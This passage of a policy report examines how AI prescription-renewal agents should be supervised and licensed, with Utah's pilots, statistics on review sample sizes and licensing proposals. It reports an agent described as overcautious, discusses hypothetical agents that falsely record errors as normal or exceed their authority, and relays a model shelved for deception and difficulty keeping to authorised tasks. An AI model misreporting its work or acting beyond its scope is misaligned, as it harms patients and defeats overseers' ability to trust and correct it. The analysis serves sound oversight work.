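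Waiting for such cases to turn up is slower. If 4% of patients have recently stopped a drug, a review of the first 50 real cases has an 87% chance of including at least one such case (1 − 0.96⁵⁰). The reviewer would still have to notice it, possibly on a screen that leaves out the same information.

Missing access needs its own rule. A locum who can't open the blood test results knows it and can phone the laboratory. An agent may receive an empty field and treat it as a sign that nothing is wrong. The deployer should make sure the agent can tell "this patient has no results" from "the results did not load", and that it escalates the second. In Mary's case, the equivalent would be an agent that reports at once that it can't order the scan.

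Ahpra's framework can put a registered nurse back under supervision when she moves to a different field, even if her record is spotless. A new version of an agent's software is more like that move than like a change of hospital. An agent with a new model or a new task should therefore retake its exam, and its work should again be reviewed before release until it has a new record.

Clinics can also copy careful locums, several of whom told Ferguson and colleagues that they took posts below their grade in unfamiliar hospitals to avoid responsibility they couldn't handle safely. An agent could begin at each new clinic with a few low-risk drugs. A narrower job would also help managers who have doubts about an agent. One consultant complained that when a locum seemed not up to the job, he could only accept the doctor or send them home and leave a gap in the rota.

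Each clinic needs a named person with the authority to switch the agent off. The deployer needs one too, and that person should receive reports from every clinic, much as a responsible officer does for a doctor. If the deployer pays the reviewing physicians, they have the same conflict of interest as a supervisor paid by the supervisee. A regulator could let the deployer pay but insist on approving the reviewers itself, as the Australian boards do.

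The report to the next employer should be easier to compile for an agent than for a locum, because software can do it from logs. It would list the agent's version, the number and type of cases, the errors that reviewers confirmed, and any problems with access to records. Two lessons from the NHS apply. The records must show which decisions the agent made, or nobody will be able to compare it with the staff. The clinic should also have to complete its part of the report to get something it wants, such as continued use of the agent, because busy managers often don't fill in forms voluntarily.

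### Where the comparison with locums fails

Supervision teaches a trainee as well as protecting her patients. If a supervisor tells a locum on Monday that the clinic files kidney results under "external letters", she will look there on Tuesday. Many agents don't learn from one case to the next, so an agent may make the same mistake on its hundredth reviewed case as on its first. The deployer can learn from those reviews how good such an agent is, but the agent improves only if someone uses the corrections to change it. That change can fix the fault at every clinic at once, but it creates a new version that someone has to check.

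Unlike a locum, an agent may start at 1,000 clinics on the same day. If physicians reviewed its first 50 cases at each clinic and spent two minutes on each case, they would need about 1,670 hours. Most of that time would go into measuring the same skill repeatedly. The deployer could instead have physicians review 1,000 cases from a mix of clinics to test that version of the agent, then ten at each clinic to find problems with local records. That would take about 370 hours. Ten cases will miss many rare local problems, so each clinic should also use the invented patients.

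Errors can also be harder to notice when they are spread over many places. A locum who made 1,000 serious errors would almost certainly be noticed, but if an agent makes one serious error a year at each of 1,000 clinics, each clinic may dismiss its own as bad luck. Somebody therefore has to collect reports from all the clinics and look for patterns, and the clinics have to send them more reliably than English employers complete exit forms.

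In Australia, responsibility for patients shifts from the supervisor to the supervisee as supervision loosens. An AI agent can't take on that responsibility, so when a physician stops checking its decisions beforehand, the deployer or another party that can bear the responsibility must take it on. The deployer and the clinic should specify in their agreement which party that is.

Locums also protect patients by turning down work. Some of the locums Ferguson and colleagues interviewed avoided hospitals they considered chaotic or unsafe. An agent works wherever a deployer installs it, even in a clinic with unreliable records and no staff to handle the cases it escalates. The deployer therefore has to check each clinic's records and staffing before switching the agent on, and refuse to do so if they are inadequate.

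## What have Utah's trials of AI prescribing shown?

Utah has written staged supervision into its contracts with several AI companies. For up to a year at first, each contract suspends some of the state rules that reserve prescribing for licensed people. In return, physicians must check a set number of the agent's decisions before the company may reduce these checks.

### What the companies agreed to

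Doctronic and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed the first of these contracts in October 2025, and patients could use the service from January 2026. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The agent matches the name and looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case. Otherwise it asks whether the drug still works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests the drug requires, so much of the decision rests on the patient's answers.

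For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every decision before the prescription goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians check every decision after the prescription has gone out, which would not count as meaningful review under Utah's draft law of November 2026. After that, they check 5–10% of renewals each month.

Doctronic's contract also lists benchmarks, such as how often the agent approves requests, how often physicians agree with it, and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician, but it sets no pass mark for any of them. The Utah Department of Commerce says in its FAQ that an agent ordinarily has to reach a numerical agreement rate before it advances. Doctronic's move to the second phase instead depends on the judgement of the state's AI office, which must approve it.

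According to the department's answers, the pilot's threshold was originally 250 prescriptions in total, and a later amendment changed it to 250 in each medication group. This explains why the contract counts 250 patients in total, while Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), published eight days after the state announced the pilot, already described 250 prescriptions in each drug class.

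Under the original rule, 250 renewals of allergy and blood pressure tablets could have allowed the agent to renew blood thinners without prior review. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes. If these are the groups in the amendment, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the agent can renew all the listed drugs without prior review. The classes are still broad, though. The cardiovascular class includes both amlodipine, a common blood pressure tablet, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug that patients can't take safely without blood tests.

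Legion Health's agent renews psychiatric medicines, such as common antidepressants, for patients who already take them. The Utah Department of Commerce's summary of Legion's agreement lists the same steps as Doctronic's but adds pass marks. Physicians must agree with the agent in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The agent may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must also hand a case to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. These automatic handovers are called hard stops.

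Nolla Health's agent goes further than either, because it diagnoses acne and issues new prescriptions. It may prescribe only a short list of creams and gels, and may not treat children, pregnant patients or severe cases. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after their release up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

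The department itself describes stricter requirements for such pilots. Two independent physicians must approve each prescription at first, and the agent can advance only after "hundreds of cases" with at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Renew about 190 common medicines | Renew psychiatric medicines | Diagnose acne and prescribe for it |
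| Review before release | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients (Becker's) or hundreds of cases (state) |
| Pass mark | None | Above 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
| Review after release | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with agreement above 99% | Up to the 500th patient (Becker's) |
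| Afterwards | 5–10% of renewals a month | Random monthly sample | Weekly sample (Becker's) or at least 10% a month (state) |

By October 2026 the state had also approved August AI, which renews medicines for chronic diseases. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) mentions a pilot in physical therapy after childbirth. Only Doctronic has been running long enough to produce much evidence.

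### The first nine months

Patients made 2,317 requests to Doctronic's agent from January to September 2026, and the agent completed fewer than 600 of them. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports these figures from data that Doctronic gave the state and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. More than 1,700 requests ended some other way, perhaps because the agent escalated or refused them, or because patients failed the identity check or gave up.

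A low completion rate can be a sign of caution. In slides for the medical licensing board, the State of Utah described the agent as generally overcautious and welcomed this. But the low rate also means most people who tried the service didn't get the quick renewal it offers. If only completed renewals count towards the 250, at most two medication groups can have reached it by the end of September.

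Doctronic has said publicly that its agent agreed with human doctors 97% of the time and caused no adverse events. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that, in the state's early data, physicians agreed with 91% of the agent's recommendations at first and 97% after a second review. Neither figure would meet the standard in Legion's contract, and only the second would meet the 95% rule for pilots like Nolla's. Doctronic's own contract sets no pass mark against which to judge the 97%.

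According to the state's first status report, about three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its physicians and the agent above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

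A later review was less reassuring. The state asked ten volunteer clinicians to check Doctronic's figures, and Nonalgorithmic reports 13 renewals flagged for safety concerns in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the agent. Agreement between two physicians is stronger evidence of a mistake than one physician's objection. How serious the result is depends on how many renewals they reviewed. Both physicians rejected about 2% if the total was 600, and about 5% if it was 250. The cases could also turn out to be mild, since a safety concern doesn't mean that a patient was injured.

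The absence of adverse events is weak evidence too. When physicians check every renewal before release, they can catch the agent's mistakes before they reach patients, so a clean record shows only that the agent and the physicians are safe together. Doctronic also only has to report the harms it knows about. A patient whose kidney function slowly declines may never connect this with a renewal, and may tell their family doctor instead of the company.

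### Why doctors objected

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately, and 11 of its 14 members signed the request. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that every refill requires a fresh look at the dose, side effects, interactions with other drugs and whether the medicine still works, and that a patient who keeps renewing without this review could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

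The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They invited the board to look at the data with them, but objected that the members had written their letter outside a public meeting. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the department, in a separate statement, dismissed the concerns as "rooted in misperceptions" and said the law had not required it to consult the board.

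Physician approval of every renewal was a good reason not to suspend the pilot in April, but the board was also worried about the later phases, when that approval ends, and the reply does not address this. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that in July the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon, and that none of the five AI specialists then overseeing the programme was a doctor. The state has since begun presenting new proposals to a working group of the medical board before approving them.

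The American College of Physicians wrote to the board's chair with a similar objection to unsupervised renewals. It described a refill request as a chance to notice a worsening illness or a complication of the drug. Some physicians approve refills without speaking to the patient, though, so these problems may have been missed under the old system too.

*When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, a critique by Jaiswal and colleagues published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026, focused on the information available to the agent. It noted that public documents don't show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. As Nonalgorithmic quotes the paper, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The drug list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine whose safe use depends on blood tests, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy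 said in its May memorandum that the list excluded medicines requiring routine laboratory monitoring. The same memorandum proposed that patients starting to renew chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, should have a recent blood test on file.

Jaiswal and colleagues also objected that responsibility is spread across the developer, a contracted physician, the state, the pharmacy and the patient. A patient whose doctor wrongly renews a drug knows whom to complain about. Doctronic asserted in its terms that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state's memorandum proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap.

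The contract keeps patients' right to sue, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance. But the contract also promises that the licensing division will not discipline a Doctronic clinician merely for being the named prescriber on the agent's renewals, as long as the clinician doesn't deal with the patient directly. That is hard to reconcile with the department's assurance that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched".

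Independent evaluation came late. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and medicine, complained in a commentary that nobody planned an independent evaluation after the launch, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. In May, the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* pointed out that these results came from Doctronic's own physicians and were based on a small sample, though the state had begun an independent review by then.

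In October the state announced outside evaluators along with its new pilots. Evaluators approved by the AI office will vet new proposals, while auditing firms and academic health organisations read anonymised logs of the agents' decisions and try to get past the agents' safeguards. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the state's experiment, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Auditors can only find mistakes in the cases they examine, so the size of the sample matters as much as their independence.

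### How much 250 cases can prove

Legion's first pass mark is above 98% agreement in 250 requests. Since 98% of 250 is 245, physicians must agree with the agent at least 246 times and can disagree at most four times. The agent's true disagreement rate is the share of cases physicians would reject if they reviewed an endless supply of similar ones. Nobody can observe this rate directly, and an agent can do better or worse than it in any particular 250 requests.

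If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of exactly k disagreements in n cases is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n cases are the disagreements. This is the binomial distribution. For an agent with a true rate of 2%, the probability of no disagreements in 250 cases is 0.98²⁵⁰, or 0.6%. The probability of exactly one is 250 × 0.02 × 0.98²⁴⁹, or 3.3%, because the disagreement could fall on any of the 250 cases. For two, three and four disagreements, the probabilities are 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7%. Adding all five gives about 44%.

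So an agent with a true agreement rate of exactly 98% passes almost half the time, even though the standard requires a rate above 98%. The third column below shows the same calculation for the second stage, which allows nine disagreements in 1,000 cases.

| True disagreement rate | Passes the first stage | Passes the second stage | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
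| 2% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 13% | almost never | almost never |
| 4% | 3% | almost never | almost never |

The two stages together are strict, but most of the strictness comes from the second, when the agent is already sending prescriptions to pharmacies before anyone has checked them. An agent whose true rate of physician objections is 2% has a 44% chance of reaching that stage. Physicians reviewing its next 1,000 renewals would then object to about 20, and patients may already be taking those drugs.

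Some disagreements are trivial, so the rate of serious errors has to be calculated separately. If physicians check 250 cases and find no serious error, the true rate, p, could still be above zero. Statisticians usually report a 95% upper confidence limit, which is the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of finding no serious error. Solving (1 − p)²⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives a limit of about 1.2%. The rule of three approximates this by dividing 3 by the number of cases (3 ÷ 250 = 1.2%).

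For 1,250 cases without a serious error, the limit is 0.24%, or about one serious error in 420 renewals. The English family doctors in Avery and colleagues' study made a severe error in about one prescription in 550, so 1,250 cases are too few to show that the agent is as safe as they were. Showing that with the same confidence would take about 1,650 cases without a serious error.

Reviews of this size will usually miss rarer errors. If an agent makes a serious error once in 10,000 renewals, there is an 88% chance (0.9999¹²⁵⁰) that a review of 1,250 cases will find none. At a million renewals a year, the same error rate would mean 100 serious errors annually. A review would need about 30,000 cases without a serious error to show that the rate was below one in 10,000.

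These figures assume that physicians notice every serious error and that the cases are independent. When a patient renews three medicines on the same day, the same kidney function is relevant to all three, so those renewals provide less evidence than three renewals for different people. Doctronic's contract originally avoided this problem by counting patients, but the amended rule counts prescriptions.

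The calculation also assumes that the agent stays the same. Doctronic's contract provides for continuous improvement, including regular updates. If the company changes the agent after the 200th case in a way that affects its decisions, physicians have only 50 cases from the new version. Even if none of those contains a serious error, they can't rule out a serious error rate of nearly 6%.

The number of cases that could go badly wrong is more informative than the total number of cases. Under the rule for pilots like Nolla's, a single missed hard stop prevents an agent from advancing, which is sensible because one such mistake can matter more than many trivial disagreements. But suppose only five of the first 100 patients have a condition that should trigger a hard stop. An agent that misses 20% of hard stops would still catch all five 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A report of "no missed hard stops"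 should therefore state how many patients should have triggered one.

Reviewing each medication group separately helps with this, but it also makes it more likely that at least one group will pass by luck. Suppose the state applied Legion's first pass mark to each of Doctronic's nine classes, and the agent's true disagreement rate was 3% in all of them. The chance that at least one class would pass is about 71%, even though none should.

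### How agreement can hide errors

A larger sample makes the agreement rate more precise, but it doesn't correct for errors the reviewing physicians miss. Suppose an agent gets 3% of renewals wrong, and the physicians catch 60% of its errors and never object to a correct decision. They then disagree with it in 1.8% of cases, and its chance of passing Legion's first stage is 53%, compared with 13% if they caught every error. If they caught no errors, its agreement rate would be 100%.

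So it matters who the reviewers are. Doctronic's physicians work for a company that earns more if the agent advances, and they may know that every objection delays it. Even honest physicians may become less attentive after approving a hundred sensible renewals in a row. Most testers in Anthropic's coding experiment likewise let a plainly dangerous command through, although physicians have more training than those testers and a professional duty to the patient.

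Doctronic's physicians also have a reason to be strict, since patients can still sue and a physician's name is on each prescription. The outside review could show which influence is stronger. If the volunteers object to the same cases much more often than Doctronic's physicians did, the 97% figure was too high.

Second reviews can also raise the agreement rate unfairly. The state's letter to the medical board describes further review of cases in which the physician and the agent disagreed. Suppose this review raised the rate from 91% to 97%. Of 1,000 decisions, physicians would first have rejected 90, and the second review would have settled 60 of those in the agent's favour. If nobody reviewed the 910 accepted decisions again, the rate could only go up. If 2% of those 910 were mistakes that the first physician had missed, reviewing every case again would have found 18 more disagreements,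 and the final rate would have been about 95%.

Even attentive physicians can disagree about a borderline renewal. According to the state's slides for the medical board, reviewers agreed with the agent as often as with each other. If the independent review confirms this, it would mean that physicians find the agent's decisions about as acceptable as a colleague's. It would also suggest that many physicians could not reach Legion's pass marks of 98% and 99%.

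But even if doctors disagree with the agent as often as they disagree with each other, the risks can be very different. Two doctors may mostly disagree about whether a patient needs a check-up first, while they disagree with the agent about whether the drug is dangerous. Doctors who have only the agent's incomplete records would also agree with one another about a renewal that a blood test would have ruled out.

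Easy cases also inflate the rate. If 1% of requests are unsafe, a program that approves every request without reading it is right 99% of the time. It would pass Legion's first stage 89% of the time and both stages 41% of the time, even if the physicians checking every case made no mistakes. To rule out such a program, examiners need to know how many of the 250 requests were unsafe and how many of those the agent stopped.

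The mix of cases can also change after the trial. The state acknowledges in its memorandum that nobody knows how the people who choose Doctronic differ from other patients. Suppose physicians reject the agent's decision in 0.5% of simple cases and 10% of complicated ones. If 4% of the trial's cases are complicated, the disagreement rate is about 0.9%, and the agent passes the first stage about 93% of the time. If the company then sells it to clinics where 30% of cases are complicated, the same agent's disagreement rate rises to nearly 3.4%.

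By escalating difficult cases, an agent deliberately changes the mix of cases it completes. Escalation is good for patients, and the state wants companies to treat it as a success. But we can learn little about the requests the agent didn't complete from a high agreement rate on those it did, and Doctronic's agent didn't complete most of its requests.

Doctronic's earlier research has a similar weakness. The company's often quoted figure of 99% agreement with clinicians on treatment came from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations, and its founders were among the researchers. The agent's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of those consultations. The two evidently recommended compatible treatments for many patients whose illness they disagreed about, perhaps because rest, fluids and a painkiller suit many complaints. An agent that misjudges a patient's condition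 is much less likely to be right by accident when it is renewing a heart drug for someone with failing kidneys.

### The case for a limited trial

Defenders of the pilot can accept most of this and reply that the critics compare the agent with an ideal renewal that many patients never get. The state's memorandum describes clinics where a covering physician works through a queue of refill requests, paying little attention to recent tests. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. Utah already lets pharmacists refill many medicines in an emergency without asking the prescriber, either for 30 days or for the quantity last dispensed. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so the people who most need another way to renew prescriptions would be the most likely to lose access to it if the state required full medical records.

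The office therefore recommended a compromise. Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment. If they declined, it would write down why and still let them use the service.

The memorandum acknowledges that its comparison has limits. An emergency physician can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them, while an agent has only a chat and a list of past prescriptions. Old test results also matter most in long-term treatment. The argument is weaker where the office cites physicians' review of every renewal as one reason why full records would add little safety, because that reason no longer applies once the first phase ends.

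In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello considers most of the roughly 190 drugs low risk but warns that a small permission can quickly grow into a much larger one. Her assessment supports a trial with a short drug list. It also supports requiring new evidence for each added drug, because a good record with cholesterol tablets is weak evidence of competence with blood thinners.

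Whether the benefits outweigh the errors depends on how many patients would otherwise go without medicine. Suppose one user in ten would have run out, and that this would have seriously harmed 1% of them. The service then prevents one serious harm per 1,000 users. If every serious error harms someone, the agent must add fewer than one serious error per 1,000 renewals to be worthwhile. Finding no serious errors in 250 cases can't rule out a rate of 12 per 1,000, and finding none in 1,250 can't rule out 2.4 per 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one per 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases with no serious errors.

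Nobody yet knows how large the benefit is. Three months in, the state had only anecdotes, such as praise for service at any hour and in several languages, because it had scheduled most measurements for later phases. The state should start these measurements earlier. Doctronic could ask each patient when their tablets will run out and whether they have another way to get more, and a researcher could later check pharmacy records to see whether patients who failed to get a renewal went without their medication.

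The defenders' argument is strongest for the first phase, when a physician checks each renewal before release and patients get faster access at little extra risk. It is weaker as a reason to end that phase after 250 cases. At two minutes each, checking 3,000 renewals would take a physician about 100 hours, a small expense for a company that hopes to serve several states. Finding enough patients would be harder, because at the rate of the first nine months, Doctronic's agent would need almost four years to complete 3,000 renewals. The company could get more evidence sooner by running the agent on old renewal requests for which physicians already know the patient's outcome, without sending anything to a pharmacy.

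## Who should license AI agents, and when should a licence be withdrawn?

Utah's contracts with AI prescribing companies are temporary exceptions to the state's licensing rules. An agent will need lasting permission to keep working after its contract ends, and somebody must be able to withdraw that permission. For medical software in the United States, the obvious candidate is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medical devices companies may sell.

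### Why device approval fits agents badly

According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and most agents. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) point out in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* that most authorised tools do one narrow task. A tool that looks for suspicious spots on lung scans can be tested on a few thousand scans with known diagnoses. A renewal agent holds conversations. Patients can describe a bruise in countless ways, and the agent may answer the same words differently each time. The FDA accepts that there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test.

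It can also be unclear who is responsible for the product. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes products in which one company builds the model, another adapts it to medicine and a third supplies plug-ins. If the first company updates its model, the agent may behave differently even though the company selling it has changed nothing.

American law also divides authority between the FDA, which regulates products, and the states, which regulate the practice of medicine. Penn LDI's *U.S. AI Boom Could Cause Health Care Costs to Soar* argues that Doctronic's renewal service meets the FDA's own definition of a device. Utah and Doctronic maintain that prescribing is a matter for the states.

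The FDA is considering a method closer to the way professions assess people. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarises the discussion paper the agency published in August 2026. A developer would first test the device on standard sets of cases, then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running it silently alongside clinicians without letting it affect any patient. The more independently a device acts, and the worse the consequences of a mistake, the more evidence the developer would need.

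Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA might compare a device with a median clinician or with the consensus of a panel. If each clinician gets 5% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, independently of the others, the majority of a three-person panel is wrong in only 0.7% of cases (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³). The panel standard would be about seven times as strict. Real clinicians make some of the same mistakes, so the gap would be smaller in practice.

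The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. Comments closed on 19 October 2026. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is not guidance and does not change policy.

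### Three licensing proposals

If the FDA adopted these ideas, device approval would look more like a licensing exam. A licence would add rules for its holder's conduct at work and a body to hear complaints. A think tank and two groups of academics have proposed licences for medical AI.

Bressman and colleagues published their proposal in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025. The second proposal, *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026), appeared in *JAMA*. The third, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (Cicero Institute, 2026), is a model bill for state legislatures. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, founded the Cicero Institute.

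| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues | Cicero Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing body | Ideally a new federal board, with roles for the FDA and state medical boards | A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight | A state official, with an advisory board |
| Entry test | "Board exams" for AI | All three USMLE steps and any relevant specialty exam | Benchmarks that the official publishes |
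| Performance required | Thresholds left open | At least the median score of recent human candidates | At least that of a "reasonably prudent" human provider, with no figure |
| Supervised period | A "residency" at an accredited centre | A set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing cases | Two years on a provisional licence, with physician review if the official requires it |
| Later checks | Updated benchmarks every year | Renewal every one or two years | Annual performance reports |
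| Withdrawal | Probation, suspension or revocation, listed in a public database | Licence expires unless renewed | Suspension if performance declines; revocation for breaking the rules |

Only Bergman and colleagues propose a numerical threshold, the median. That is a strict standard for people but may be an easy one for AI, and Bean and colleagues showed that a model can do well on written cases without helping the people who consult it. The supervised period would therefore be the main test, but according to Penn LDI, Bergman asks only that the agent perform adequately during it. None of the proposals sets a limit on how many serious errors an agent may make on real patients.

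Both academic proposals tie the licence to a particular job. In Bergman's example, an agent at a rural clinic that has lost its doctors might take patients' histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. Bressman and colleagues would also let each hospital grant an agent narrower privileges than its licence allows, and switch the agent off if it missed local targets. Under their plan, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for an agent with a restricted licence, and the developer would become liable as the agent gained independence.

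### How the Cicero bill would work

The Cicero bill licenses companies. Version 2.0, from August 2026, has three classes of licence: Class A for services that rely on state permission, Class B for those with FDA clearance, and Class C for coaching, therapy or monitoring that starts from an existing diagnosis. Each licence also has an autonomy level. L0 is for exempt tools whose makers want a licence anyway, L1 for advice on critical conditions, L2 for systems that act while a human can intervene, and L3 for systems that act alone. A company whose agent renewed prescriptions on its own, without FDA clearance, would need a Class A licence at L3. The agent could prescribe any drug within its approved scope except controlled substances.

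The state would have 30 days to ask for missing documents and normally another 90 to decide. If it missed the second deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence after swearing that it met the requirements. That licence would last 90 days or until the state decided. The rule stops officials from blocking a company by ignoring its application, but it could let an agent treat patients alone because an office was short of staff. An automatic licence that allowed only work that is reviewed before release would be safer and would still let the company start.

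Restrictions would be harder to pass. Any general rule that materially narrowed what licensed AI may do, or made it much harder to enter the market, would need the votes of two thirds of the nine advisory board members, so four could block it. The official would also have to show that no milder rule would do, and provide substantial evidence of a risk to patients, which for rare errors may not exist until patients have been hurt. These conditions explicitly cover the performance benchmarks that the state must publish, so four members could block a strict benchmark, while relaxing one would need no special majority.

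Another clause weakens the limits on early trials. The state may cap the number of patients or confine an agent to certain counties, but neither limit applies to patients who have a physician's certification of, for example, severe illness or no timely access to a doctor. A trial capped at 250 patients could therefore add any number of severely ill patients with that certification. The state could still restrict the agent's tasks and require physicians to review its decisions.

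In support of the bill, the institute argues that shortages of doctors already harm patients, and that people will use AI for medical help whether or not legislators allow it. This is a good argument for licensing, since a licensed agent with insurance and reporting duties is probably safer than an unregulated chatbot. But it isn't a reason to make a benchmark harder to tighten than to loosen.

Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither passed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). The institute posted version 2.1 in September. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of state lawmakers and businesses that writes model bills, has posted a nearly identical text, the *Clinical AI Services Act*. It is only a draft that a member submitted, and it isn't among the 74 policies ALEC approved at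 its 2026 annual meeting.

### Bills in Congress

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA approved it. *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (ABC News, 2025) reports that the bill doesn't specify which drugs the AI could prescribe, in what settings, or whether a physician would have to review its decisions. The bill also sets no performance standard. The House sent it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, where a similar bill from 2023 stalled. This one will lapse too unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

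Senator Bill Cassidy's proposals are at an earlier stage. The Senate health committee, which he chairs, has published a report on reforming the FDA that covers AI and software supporting clinical decisions, according to the College of American Pathologists' *FDA modernization proposals target AI, digital tools*. The committee says the report reflects initial input for a bipartisan reform process. Neither a committee report nor a discussion draft changes the law.

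### An AI law firm in England

In 2025 England's Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, a business built around AI, without creating a new kind of licence. Its system helps businesses recover small unpaid debts through the courts, drafting reminders, formal demands and court documents.

Before approving the firm, the SRA sought assurances about how it would check the quality of its work, protect confidential information, avoid conflicts of interest and deal with invented facts. The SRA did not announce a maximum error rate. The system can't propose case law, which prevents it from citing invented cases, as the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* did. It needs the client's approval before taking a step. Named solicitors are accountable for everything it produces, and the firm must carry insurance. Co-founder Philip Young said at the launch that he was checking every output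 and planned to move to checking samples.

This arrangement puts a person's career at stake, because the SRA can discipline solicitors who let bad documents through if such documents keep reaching the courts. The Cicero bill also requires a physician as medical director for agents at L2 and L3, but that role alone would not make the physician liable for what the agent does. Other licensing boards could not penalise people for lawfully taking part in the service. A state that adopted the bill could come closer to the English model by making the medical director answerable for the agent's supervision.

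The English example is encouraging but limited, because a mistaken demand for a small debt is usually easy to correct and a business knows whether a customer has paid. By contrast, a patient approving a prescription renewal may not know that their kidneys are failing.

### Honesty and authority

Professions also remove people who are skilled but can't be trusted. In *Bolton v Law Society* (1994), the English Court of Appeal restored a two-year suspension for a solicitor who had released a lender's money improperly, although the disciplinary tribunal had not found him dishonest. Sir Thomas Bingham said that clients must be able to trust a solicitor "to the ends of the earth", and that a dishonest one should almost always lose the right to practise. British medical tribunals can suspend a doctor for up to 18 months before anyone has proved the allegations, if necessary to protect the public.

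An error rate doesn't measure this kind of fitness. Suppose two agents each get 100 of 10,000 renewals wrong. One later flags 80 of its mistakes so that a physician can correct them, while the other records every renewal as normal. The second agent leaves five times as many mistakes uncorrected. Its false records also undermine the evidence a board would use to make its decisions.

An error rate can miss cases where an agent exceeds its authority. If an agent renews a controlled drug that it isn't authorised to handle, and the patient needed the drug, a reviewer may count the decision as correct. A hospital would still take action against a locum who operated without permission, even if the operation went well, because the next one might go badly.

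A board can count how often an agent makes false statements about its own work and how often it acts outside its permitted scope, and report both separately from ordinary errors. It needn't decide whether software can intend to deceive.

### Two cases from 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed that the model had missed the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

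A power to suspend would have changed nothing here, because OpenAI stopped the release itself. A duty to report the failed tests could have helped, because a licensing board could then have asked whether models already at work had the same fault, and required the next model to pass the same tests. The board would also have known about the problem if OpenAI had decided to release the model anyway. The Cicero bill requires companies to report injuries, near misses, and malfunctions that affect patients' care, but not tests that a model fails before release.

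Such a duty could backfire if companies ran fewer tests to avoid having bad results to report. American aviation faced a similar problem, so pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system that NASA runs can usually avoid a penalty. A board could likewise agree to punish developers only for concealing failed tests, not for failed tests they report on time.

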